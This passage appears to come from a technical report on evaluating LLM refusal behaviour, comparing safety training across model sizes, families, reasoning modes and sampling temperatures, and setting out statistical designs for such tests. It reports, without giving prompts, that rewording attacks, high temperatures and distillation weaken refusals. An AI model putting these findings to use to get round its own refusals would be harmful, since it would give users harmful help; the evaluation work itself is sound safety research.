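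The distilled model's score fell from 96.6 to 73.4 on mostly plain harmful requests and from 55.4 to 43.9 on disguised ones. The disguised score is better evidence that refusals weakened, because a score of zero on the two content-moderation tests included in the plain score could alone explain up to 22 of the 23 points lost there. The 11.5-point fall on disguised requests is about as large as the gap between the original Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same tests.

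### Same weights, with and without reasoning

Results from two tests of the same weights can differ by more than results for different model sizes, and neither size nor training can explain that difference. On SORRY-Bench without added attacks, having Qwen 3 32B reason before answering raised its rate of unsafe replies from 7.0% to 21.9%. Li and colleagues found unsafe reasoning in 16.8% of these replies and an unsafe final answer in 13.3%, so 8.2% were unsafe in both parts, 8.6% only in the reasoning, and 5.1% only in the answer.

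For final answers alone, reasoning raised the rate by 6.3 points. The 8B and 32B models differed by only 1.8 points in either mode. Sampling settings were the same in both modes, so they can't have caused the increase.

The effect of reasoning varies by model. With Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, reasoning reduced unsafe answers from 14.9% to 9.1%. Reasoning also tends to protect models in the strongest attack condition, where GPT-OSS-120B gave no unsafe replies on AdvBench with reasoning but had an attack success rate of 35.2% without it. Comparing two model sizes when only one reasons by default could therefore make either one look safer.

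### One method at several sizes

A more direct way to test the effect of size is to give several models the same safety training. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, did this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt. Let Δ be the log-probability of the safe reply minus that of the unsafe one. For each pair, DPO reduces the loss

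−ln σ(β(Δ − Δ_ref)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Δ_ref is the same difference in a fixed reference copy of the model, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. The loss falls as Δ grows, so DPO increases Δ in favour of the safe reply.

Standard DPO presents the pairs in random order. Kumar and colleagues compared it with a staged version that starts with easy pairs, those where the untrained model's reply is closer to the safe reply than to the unsafe one. They divided the pairs into three stages of increasing difficulty. Within each stage, training starts with only the easiest pairs and expands to the easier half a quarter of the way through. At the end of each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model.

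They applied both methods to Qwen 3 at 1.7B, 4B and 8B, starting from versions that other people had modified to remove refusals. The table gives the average rate of harmful replies on AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests. The ranges are calculated from the reported gaps and the reported rates of 2% to 8% for staged training at all three sizes.

| Size | Staged DPO | Standard DPO | Gap |
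|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 2–8% | about 4–10% | 1.6 points |
| 4B | 2–8% | about 15–21% | 13 points |
| 8B | 4% | 33% | 29 points |

Under standard training, the largest model is by far the least safe, while under staged training size hardly matters. The attack tests show a similar pattern, with a gap between the two training methods of about 5 points at 1.7B and 26 to 27 points at the other two sizes. If these results hold up, the effect of size depends on the training method, so a family comparison cannot find a single effect of size.

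But each result comes from a single training run. When Kumar and colleagues repeated standard DPO on the 8B model with three training seeds, its harmful-response rate on AdvBench averaged 45.9% with a standard deviation of 10.3 points, so a single run could land far from the average. The 8B starting model also came from a different maker than the 1.7B and 4B models, one that may have removed the refusals in a way that made them harder to restore. The rise from 1.7B to 4B is better evidence of a size effect because those two models share a maker.

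### The same training in different families

If two models of similar size come from different developers and one is much safer, people also infer that its developer trained it better. The main experiment by Kumar and colleagues shows why this can be wrong. They gave three models from different families nearly the same training data and settings, with three training seeds each. The table gives average harmful-response rates on the same three benchmarks.

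| Model | Before training | After standard DPO | After staged DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92% | 22% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 89% | 38% | 13% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 74% | 10% | 3% |

Yi, from the Chinese developer 01.AI, was already the least harmful model before the safety training. Llama and Qwen started within four points of each other, but standard DPO left them 16 points apart. Both had the same safety training, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps pretraining, the developers' earlier post-training or the way people had removed the refusals. Staged DPO then closed the gap almost completely. A model may therefore look less safe because its developer used a method that suits it badly, even if the developer put just as much effort into safety.

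Kumar and colleagues also applied standard DPO to the original releases, with their refusals intact. All three then had average harmful-response rates of about 2%. On these benchmarks, the developers' training had hidden nearly all of the differences that appeared once the refusals were gone.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, applied DPO to four models that already had safety training: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B. For each model, they paired its own unsafe replies with safe replies from other models. They tested each model on topics and attack styles they had left out of the training. Before this training, the larger models were significantly safer than the smaller ones on the two hardest benchmarks. During the training, model family mattered more than size. Llama 3.1 8B became safer than Qwen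 2.5 72B, a model nine times its size, after only 1,000 training examples.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used different training settings for small and large models, so the 8B model's overtaking of the 72B model doesn't isolate the effect of size. A thousand examples gave a small model 125 updates in batches of 8 and a large model about 16 in batches of 64, though the large model's learning rate was ten times higher. Llama 8B and Qwen 7B had the same settings, which makes comparing them fairer. Llama improved quickly, while Qwen improved roughly in proportion to the amount of data. The researchers looked for an explanation in the developers' reports and found none. Both families were pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens and had some DPO before release.

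### Three meanings of robust safety training

"Robust safety training" can mean that a model rarely gives harmful answers, that it refuses by a wide margin, or that its refusals survive further training. A model can be robust in one of these senses but not the others.

Most of the results above measure only how often models give harmful answers: those for the two Qwen 3 30B releases, the tests with and without reasoning, and the added training by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues. A model can also achieve a low rate by refusing too much. In the Garcia-Gasulla study, Llama 3.1 70B was the safest of the four models after training on nearly 4,000 examples, but it also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. Llama 3.1 8B began to do the same with much larger training sets, while Qwen 2.5 72B did not, even with 100,000 examples.

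The staged-training experiment is the only one here that measures anything like the margin between refusal and compliance. On held-out pairs, staged training raised the share in which the model preferred the safe reply by only one to three percentage points, but it made the average Δ about 2.5 times as large as under standard DPO. The average success rate over five kinds of attack fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. We would expect this drop if attacks work by reducing the margin. But the evidence is indirect, because Δ compares two particular replies, while the margin in the two-option model compares all refusals with all compliant replies.

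The wider gap also extended well beyond the opening words. Kumar and colleagues measured how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in known unsafe replies. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the average reduction was 3.3 under standard DPO and 9.0 under staged DPO, making a token about 27 times and 8,100 times less likely, respectively. A model trained with staged DPO should therefore be more likely to stop partway through a harmful answer and should flip less often at high temperatures. They did not test flips, because they varied the training seed and ran each benchmark only once per trained model.

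Llama 3.1 70B lost most of its refusals when it was trained further by distillation from R1. Neither DPO study tested whether refusals survive further training, because neither trained its models on anything else after DPO. A model that learns to refuse quickly may also forget quickly. Llama improved faster than Qwen under added safety training and did badly under distillation, but one model family is too little evidence for a general rule.

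A wide margin could help a model keep refusing after further training. Suppose that training lowers every margin by 2.8, the shift that would multiply the odds of compliance by 16.5 at temperature 1. Compliance would rise from 4.7% to 45% on a prompt with a margin of 3, but only from 0.03% to 0.5% on one with a margin of 8. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the model would refuse both prompts before and after the training, so testing only at that setting would not reveal the change.

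Further training may not lower all margins equally, though. Deniz and colleagues compared the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B before and after distillation, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for activations that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.09 after distillation from R1 and 0.83 after a different distillation method used for the Cogito models. If training changes a model as much as R1 distillation seems to have, a wide margin beforehand may offer little protection. The comparison used only 50 sentiment-classification prompts, so the activations for harmful requests may have changed less.

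## Testing stability across sizes and settings together

The stability of a model's refusals is distinct from their frequency. A model that rarely gives harmful answers has few chances to switch between refusing and giving one, so a large model may switch less often than a small one only because it refuses more.

Comparing safety stability across model sizes and decoding settings requires varying both on the same harmful prompts. Larsen's four models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, are too similar in size for this comparison. Howard and colleagues' test is better suited to it because their seven models include three sizes of Google's Gemma 4, each run at three temperatures with ten seeds.

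### Three sizes of Gemma 4

The three Gemma 4 models ran with the same top-p and top-k, without reasoning, and with at most 128 tokens per reply. The table combines results from three benchmarks, which together contain 1,300 prompts that a model should refuse and 1,350 that it should answer. The last three columns give the share of the prompts a model refused under greedy decoding, harmful or not, that received at least one coherent non-refusal in ten sampled replies.

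| Model | Harmful prompts refused, greedy | Harmful prompts refused, T = 2 | Refusals lost at least once, T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 83.5% | 82.3% | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 86.7% | 80.8% | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 79.2% | 78.3% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |

The 12B model has the steadiest refusals but refuses the fewest harmful prompts. E4B refuses the most under greedy decoding, but its refusal rate drops the most under sampling. At temperature 2 it refuses slightly less often than E2B, though the 1.5-point gap could easily be chance.

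The last three columns include needless refusals of harmless prompts, which are probably easier to lose. Of the greedy refusals, 228 of E2B's, 183 of E4B's and 87 of the 12B model's were needless. At temperature 2, E4B lost 500 refusals at least once. Even if these included all 183 needless ones, E4B lost at least 28% of its refusals of harmful prompts. By the same reasoning, the 12B model lost between 7% and 16% of its refusals of harmful prompts, and E2B between 4% and 25%. E4B is therefore the least stable on harmful prompts, and either of the other two could be the most stable, so stability did not rise steadily with size.

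The selection of prompts may also make the 12B model look more stable than it is. If it answers borderline prompts under greedy decoding, those prompts are not counted, which leaves only its firmest refusals. A flip rate over all the harmful prompts would avoid this. When a model stops refusing a prompt, its answer is not always harmful.

Of the two newer Qwen models in the study, Qwen 3.5 9B lost 20.6% of its refusals at least once at temperature 2, and Qwen 3.8 27B lost 28.4%. The models also belong to different generations and ran with different sampling rules, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

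### Indirect evidence

Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, measured how well models solve grade-school math problems when a program blocks the most probable token at the start of each word, so the model has to continue from its second choice. The score is the share of problems the model still solves, out of those it solved normally.

| Qwen 2.5 model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
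|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6% | 6% |
| 7B | 8% | 48% |
| 32B | 59% | 93% |
| 72B | 39% | 85% |

The larger models mostly recover better, and post-training helps a great deal from 7B upwards. A stable refusal requires a similar ability, since the model must still refuse after sampling an unusual opening. But the benefit of post-training depends on the model family. It raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B only from 14% to 16%, while at 70B it raised a similar score from 36% to 75%.

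Most of these sizes were tested on only 100 problems, so the drop from 93% to 85% could be due to chance. Post-training also made little difference on factual questions, so there is no strong reason to expect the mathematics result to carry over to refusals. Kamijo and colleagues suggest using the method to examine refusals but do not report doing so.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found a similar trend with size in six Qwen 3 models from 0.6B to 32B. The larger models were both more accurate and more consistent across paraphrases of a question. The two results are hard to separate, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to change its answer.

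Results from personality questionnaires are less encouraging. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters and collected more than two million responses. Even models above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point scales, and reordering the questions alone could shift scores considerably. Developers train models much harder to refuse dangerous requests than to answer personality questions in a particular way, so these results are only weak evidence about safety. They are still a reason not to assume that larger models are more stable.

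The evidence on rewording does concern harmful requests. In the 16 models that Klerings and colleagues tested, the worst rewording raised the any-of-ten attack success rate by anywhere from 15 percentage points (Tulu 3 70B) to 71 (Apertus 8B). The larger model was more affected in three of the eight families (Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek). Repeated runs of a single wording could still show a different trend.

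### A crossed design

A crossed design tests every model at every setting on every prompt. With three families, three sizes in each and four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), this gives 36 combinations. Testing only two sizes per family would miss a dip like the one at E4B. All the sizes in a family should come from the same release, and evaluators should check the developer's report for differences in post-training.

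Evaluators should also check that the models are different. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, tested 20 named models and found that two of them, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical sets of answers to every question.

Testers should read the prompts before the test starts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten published "harmful" prompts about political activities and found only one where answering would clearly break the relevant policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. Prompts like these draw inconsistent replies for reasons unrelated to the strength of a model's safety training.

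All the models should run at the same numerical precision. In the mathematics study, switching between 16-bit and 4-bit precision usually changed accuracy by no more than seven points, but in one test of Qwen 2.5 14B, accuracy went from 62% to 44%. If the largest model fits on the available hardware only at 4 bits, the smaller ones should run at 4 bits too. The server should also be the same throughout.

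The judge must recognise refusals however they are worded. Howard and colleagues classified Qwen 2.5 7B's replies to harmful prompts that it had refused under greedy decoding. As the temperature rose from 1 to 2, the share of replies opening with a stock refusal phrase fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, but the share that their judges counted as refusals fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%. A scorer based on stock phrases would have greatly overstated the effect of temperature on refusals.

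### A model for the results

A logistic regression can separate the effects of family, size and temperature. Let p be the chance that model m, from family f, gives a harmful answer to prompt i. Let s be the number of times its size has doubled from 8B, so that a 1B model has s = −3 and a 64B model has s = 3. Let t be the temperature. Then

log(p / (1 − p)) = a_f + b_f s + c_f t + d_f s t + u_i + v_im + w_im t

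Each family has its own coefficients a, b, c and d. The other three terms are random effects, which the regression treats as draws from bell curves centred on zero. u_i is how risky prompt i is for all models, v_im is how much riskier it is for model m, and w_im is how temperature affects model m on that prompt.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b differs between families | A larger size helps safety in some families more than in others, or harms it |
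| c differs between families | The same rise in temperature weakens refusals more in some families |
| d is below zero | Higher temperatures weaken the refusals of larger models less |
| d differs between families | Whether larger models withstand temperature better depends on the family |

If c is 1 and d is −0.2, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 triples the odds of a harmful answer for a 1B model but multiplies them by only 1.3 for a 64B model. As with Pal's log-odds shifts, equal changes in odds can produce very different changes in percentage points.

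Temperature appears to affect some models more than others. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) tested models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found that attack success rates rose with temperature for most of them, but the rate for Nemotron 3 Nano 30B barely changed (53.3% to 53.9%).

The coefficients in the table describe how often models give harmful answers, not how stable those answers are. Stability depends on the spread of the prompt effects, mainly v_im. Failures concentrate on particular prompts when the spread is wide, as in model A, but chance determines which prompts fail when it is near zero, as in model B. To test whether larger models are more stable, evaluators should let the spread of v_im vary with size. If it grows with size, outcomes in larger models depend more on the prompt and less on chance. A simpler check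 is to compare Fleiss' kappa, the chance-corrected agreement between runs, across sizes.

Temperature needs careful handling because, as the two-option model predicts, it can push different prompts in opposite directions. The term w_im allows for this.

Even for a single prompt, the effect of temperature may not be linear. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, drew about 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using programming, mathematics and reasoning problems. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. Either the model always succeeded at temperature 0 and did worse as the temperature rose, or it always failed at 0, improved up to some temperature and then got worse again. If harmful answers behave similarly, a prompt that a model refuses at temperature 0 would become more likely to produce a harmful answer as the temperature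 rises, up to a point, and then less likely as the text becomes incoherent.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tests OLMo 3 7B at a range of temperatures. On one set of prompts, the rate of unsafe answers stayed between 3.0% and 3.9% up to temperature 1, rose to 8.3% at 1.3 and fell to 5.7% at 1.6. By 1.6 the model's output had broken down, so it fulfilled no requests on SORRY-Bench. A regression that covers such a range should give each temperature its own coefficient. Greedy results belong in a separate analysis, since under greedy decoding each prompt's probability of an unsafe answer is, in principle, exactly 0 or 1.

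The design has only nine models, so each family's size trend rests on three points no matter how many replies each model gives. An unlucky training run could distort that trend, and testing more prompts would not reveal the distortion. The results are therefore good evidence about those nine models but only weak evidence about model families in general.

### Common settings and recommended settings

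Running all models at one common setting can give a different ranking from running each at its developer's recommended setting. In the example below, every prompt has a margin of 3 for model G and 4 for model H. G's developer recommends a temperature of 0.6 and H's recommends 1.

| | Model G | Model H | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety level, both at temperature 1 | 4.7% | 1.8% | H |
| Two-run flip rate, both at temperature 1 | 9.0% | 3.5% | H |
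| Safety level, recommended settings | 0.7% | 1.8% | G |
| Two-run flip rate, recommended settings | 1.3% | 3.5% | G |

Model H refuses by a wider margin, so comparing the models at a common setting better shows which training produced stronger refusals. But people who use the recommended settings get fewer harmful answers from G. Both results matter for an open-weight model because its users can change the temperature. Within a family, the two results don't conflict if the developer recommends the same settings for every size, as in the Gemma 4 test.

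Testing models at the same sampling settings does not always make the comparison fair. When Howard and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with its default top-p of 0.9, their detector flagged 70.5% of its replies as garbled at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2, so they had to use a different sampling rule for Llama. Shared temperatures should therefore stay within the range where all the models produce coherent text.

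The same temperature can also affect two models' outputs by different amounts, because some models concentrate their probability on fewer tokens. In the mathematics study, blocking the first choice left most instruction-tuned models with a much less probable token than their base versions had. Testing several common temperatures at least shows whether a ranking depends on the temperature chosen.

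### Prompts or runs

Extra prompts and extra runs reduce different parts of the error. If V_b is the variance between prompts and V_w the variance between runs of the same prompt, then the standard error of the safety level for N prompts with n runs each is

SE = √(V_b / N + V_w / (N n))

Suppose V_b is 0.06 and V_w is 0.03. Their sum, 0.09, corresponds to a safety level of 10%. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points for one run per prompt and 1.25 for ten, so ten times as many replies reduce the error by only a sixth.

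The next table divides 4,000 replies in different ways. The last column is also based on the assumption that the probabilities vary between prompts according to a beta distribution with the same variances. Under this distribution, the model refuses most prompts almost every time and answers a few almost every time.

| Prompts × runs | Standard error of the level | Standard error of the two-run flip rate |
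|---|---|---|
| 4,000 × 1 | 0.47 points | no estimate possible |
| 2,000 × 2 | 0.61 points | 0.53 points |
| 1,000 × 4 | 0.82 points | 0.55 points |
| 400 × 10 | 1.25 points | 0.73 points |
| 40 × 100 | 3.9 points | 2.1 points |

Estimating the safety level more precisely takes more prompts. Measuring stability takes repeated runs, but two to four runs per prompt are enough to estimate the average flip rate, and beyond that the money is better spent on new prompts. Many runs per prompt are worthwhile when evaluators want to know which prompts are unstable. If a model answers a prompt half the time, the estimate of that probability has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten runs and 5 points with 100. Extra runs also help when there are no more good prompts to add.

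With 1,000 prompts and four runs, the full design of 36 combinations would produce 144,000 replies. Evaluators can reduce this number by running fewer greedy repeats, or by doing many runs on only a random subset of the prompts.

The calculation treats the prompts as a sample from a larger set of requests. For claims about only these 400 prompts, the variance between prompts does not contribute to the standard error, which falls to 0.87 points with one run and 0.27 with ten.

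### Paired differences and clusters

Two models that answer the same prompts usually find many of the same ones difficult. Comparing them prompt by prompt removes this shared variation. If D_i is the difference between their harmful-response rates on prompt i, then

SE of the difference = standard deviation of D_i / √N

In the example with 400 prompts, suppose both models have the same variances and their underlying probabilities have a correlation of 0.7 across prompts.

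| | One run per prompt | Ten runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the pairing | 2.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Using the pairing | 1.5 points | 1.0 points |

Extra runs help more here than they did for estimating a single model's level, because pairing removes much of the variance between prompts and leaves the variance that more runs can reduce. A true difference of 3 points would be hard to detect with one run but fairly easy with ten.

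Small benchmarks remain imprecise even with pairing. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compared ways of improving answers to test questions, reported standard errors of 1.3 to 3.2 points for paired differences on 150 questions. With errors that large, differences smaller than about 2.5 to 6 points would not be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Halving the standard errors would take four times as many questions.

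Replies to the same prompt form a cluster and must not count as independent evidence. If each of the prompts has n replies and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between prompts, the effective number of replies is

effective number = total replies / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the budget example ρ is two thirds, so ten replies to each of 400 prompts give as much information as 571 independent replies. Treating all 4,000 as independent would give a standard error of 0.47 points instead of the correct 1.25. The effective sample size can shrink far more for very consistent models. *GYROval* collected between 6,338 and 11,200 responses from each model, but because most models nearly always gave the same answer to the same question, the effective sample size was only 214 to 296.

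Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired differences and clustered standard errors for language-model benchmarks. Each cluster should be the largest group of related prompts, so a benchmark with eight wordings of each of 100 requests has 100 clusters, not 800. Klerings and colleagues accounted for this clustering with a paired bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. They resampled the requests with replacement 10,000 times, keeping all the wordings of each request together and picking the worst wording again each time. Evaluators can do the same for a crossed design by keeping all of a prompt's replies together across models, temperatures and runs.

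Replies can also cluster by seed. For Gemma 4 E4B at temperature 2, the share of greedy refusals preserved on the 967 refused WildJailbreak prompts had a standard deviation of 5.1 points between seeds. If the replies were independent, it would be at most 1.1 points. The excess is probably because all the prompts in a run shared one seed, and therefore one sequence of random numbers, so an unlucky sequence could affect many prompts at once. The gap between E4B and E2B on these prompts is 6.9 points, which is large enough to hold up despite this extra noise. A bootstrap over prompts would miss this error. Evaluators can avoid it by using a different seed for each prompt in each run, and they can reuse the same list of seeds for each model.

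Some errors appear only when evaluators repeat the whole test. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded requests, repeated its greedy runs four to eight times per model. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the refusal labels changed, and one of its main scores moved by 0.01 to 0.06. The paper treats that range as the smallest difference its test can resolve, and notes that its bootstrap could not detect the cause. A crossed design needs a similar check, with at least one model run twice under identical settings.

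Nine models also form 36 pairs. If none of them really differed, testing every pair at the 5% significance level would still produce about two false differences on average. Evaluators should decide in advance which comparisons matter, or correct for the number of comparisons they make.

### What to report

Another team can repeat the comparison only if the report covers every choice that could change a label.

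| Part of the test | What to state |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact version, total and active parameters, numerical precision, reasoning on or off, known differences in post-training |
| Prompts | Full list or how to obtain it, number per topic, duplicates removed, any disguise or rewording |
| Decoding | Temperature, top-p, top-k, repetition penalties, length limit, system prompt, chat format, number of runs, how seeds were assigned |
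| Server | Software version, hardware, batch sizes, and dates for hosted models |
| Judge | Model, instructions and settings, definition of harm, error rates for each tested model, treatment of partial and unreadable replies |
| Results | Safety level and two-run flip rate for each model and setting, clustered standard errors, paired differences, disagreement between identical reruns |

The report must also state how it combines several replies into one success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of the attack success rate are often ambiguous and that the code released with a paper often leaves out the calculation. They ran new experiments because the data from earlier work were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

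The best safeguard is to publish a file with one row per reply, giving the model, prompt, setting, seed and label. Evaluators can leave the harmful text out of this file and share the replies only with other researchers. Another team can then use the file to calculate a flip rate or the chance of at least one failure in ten tries, or to apply a different definition of harm that uses the same labels. For Gemma 4, such a file would give exact counts of refusals lost on harmful prompts instead of wide ranges.
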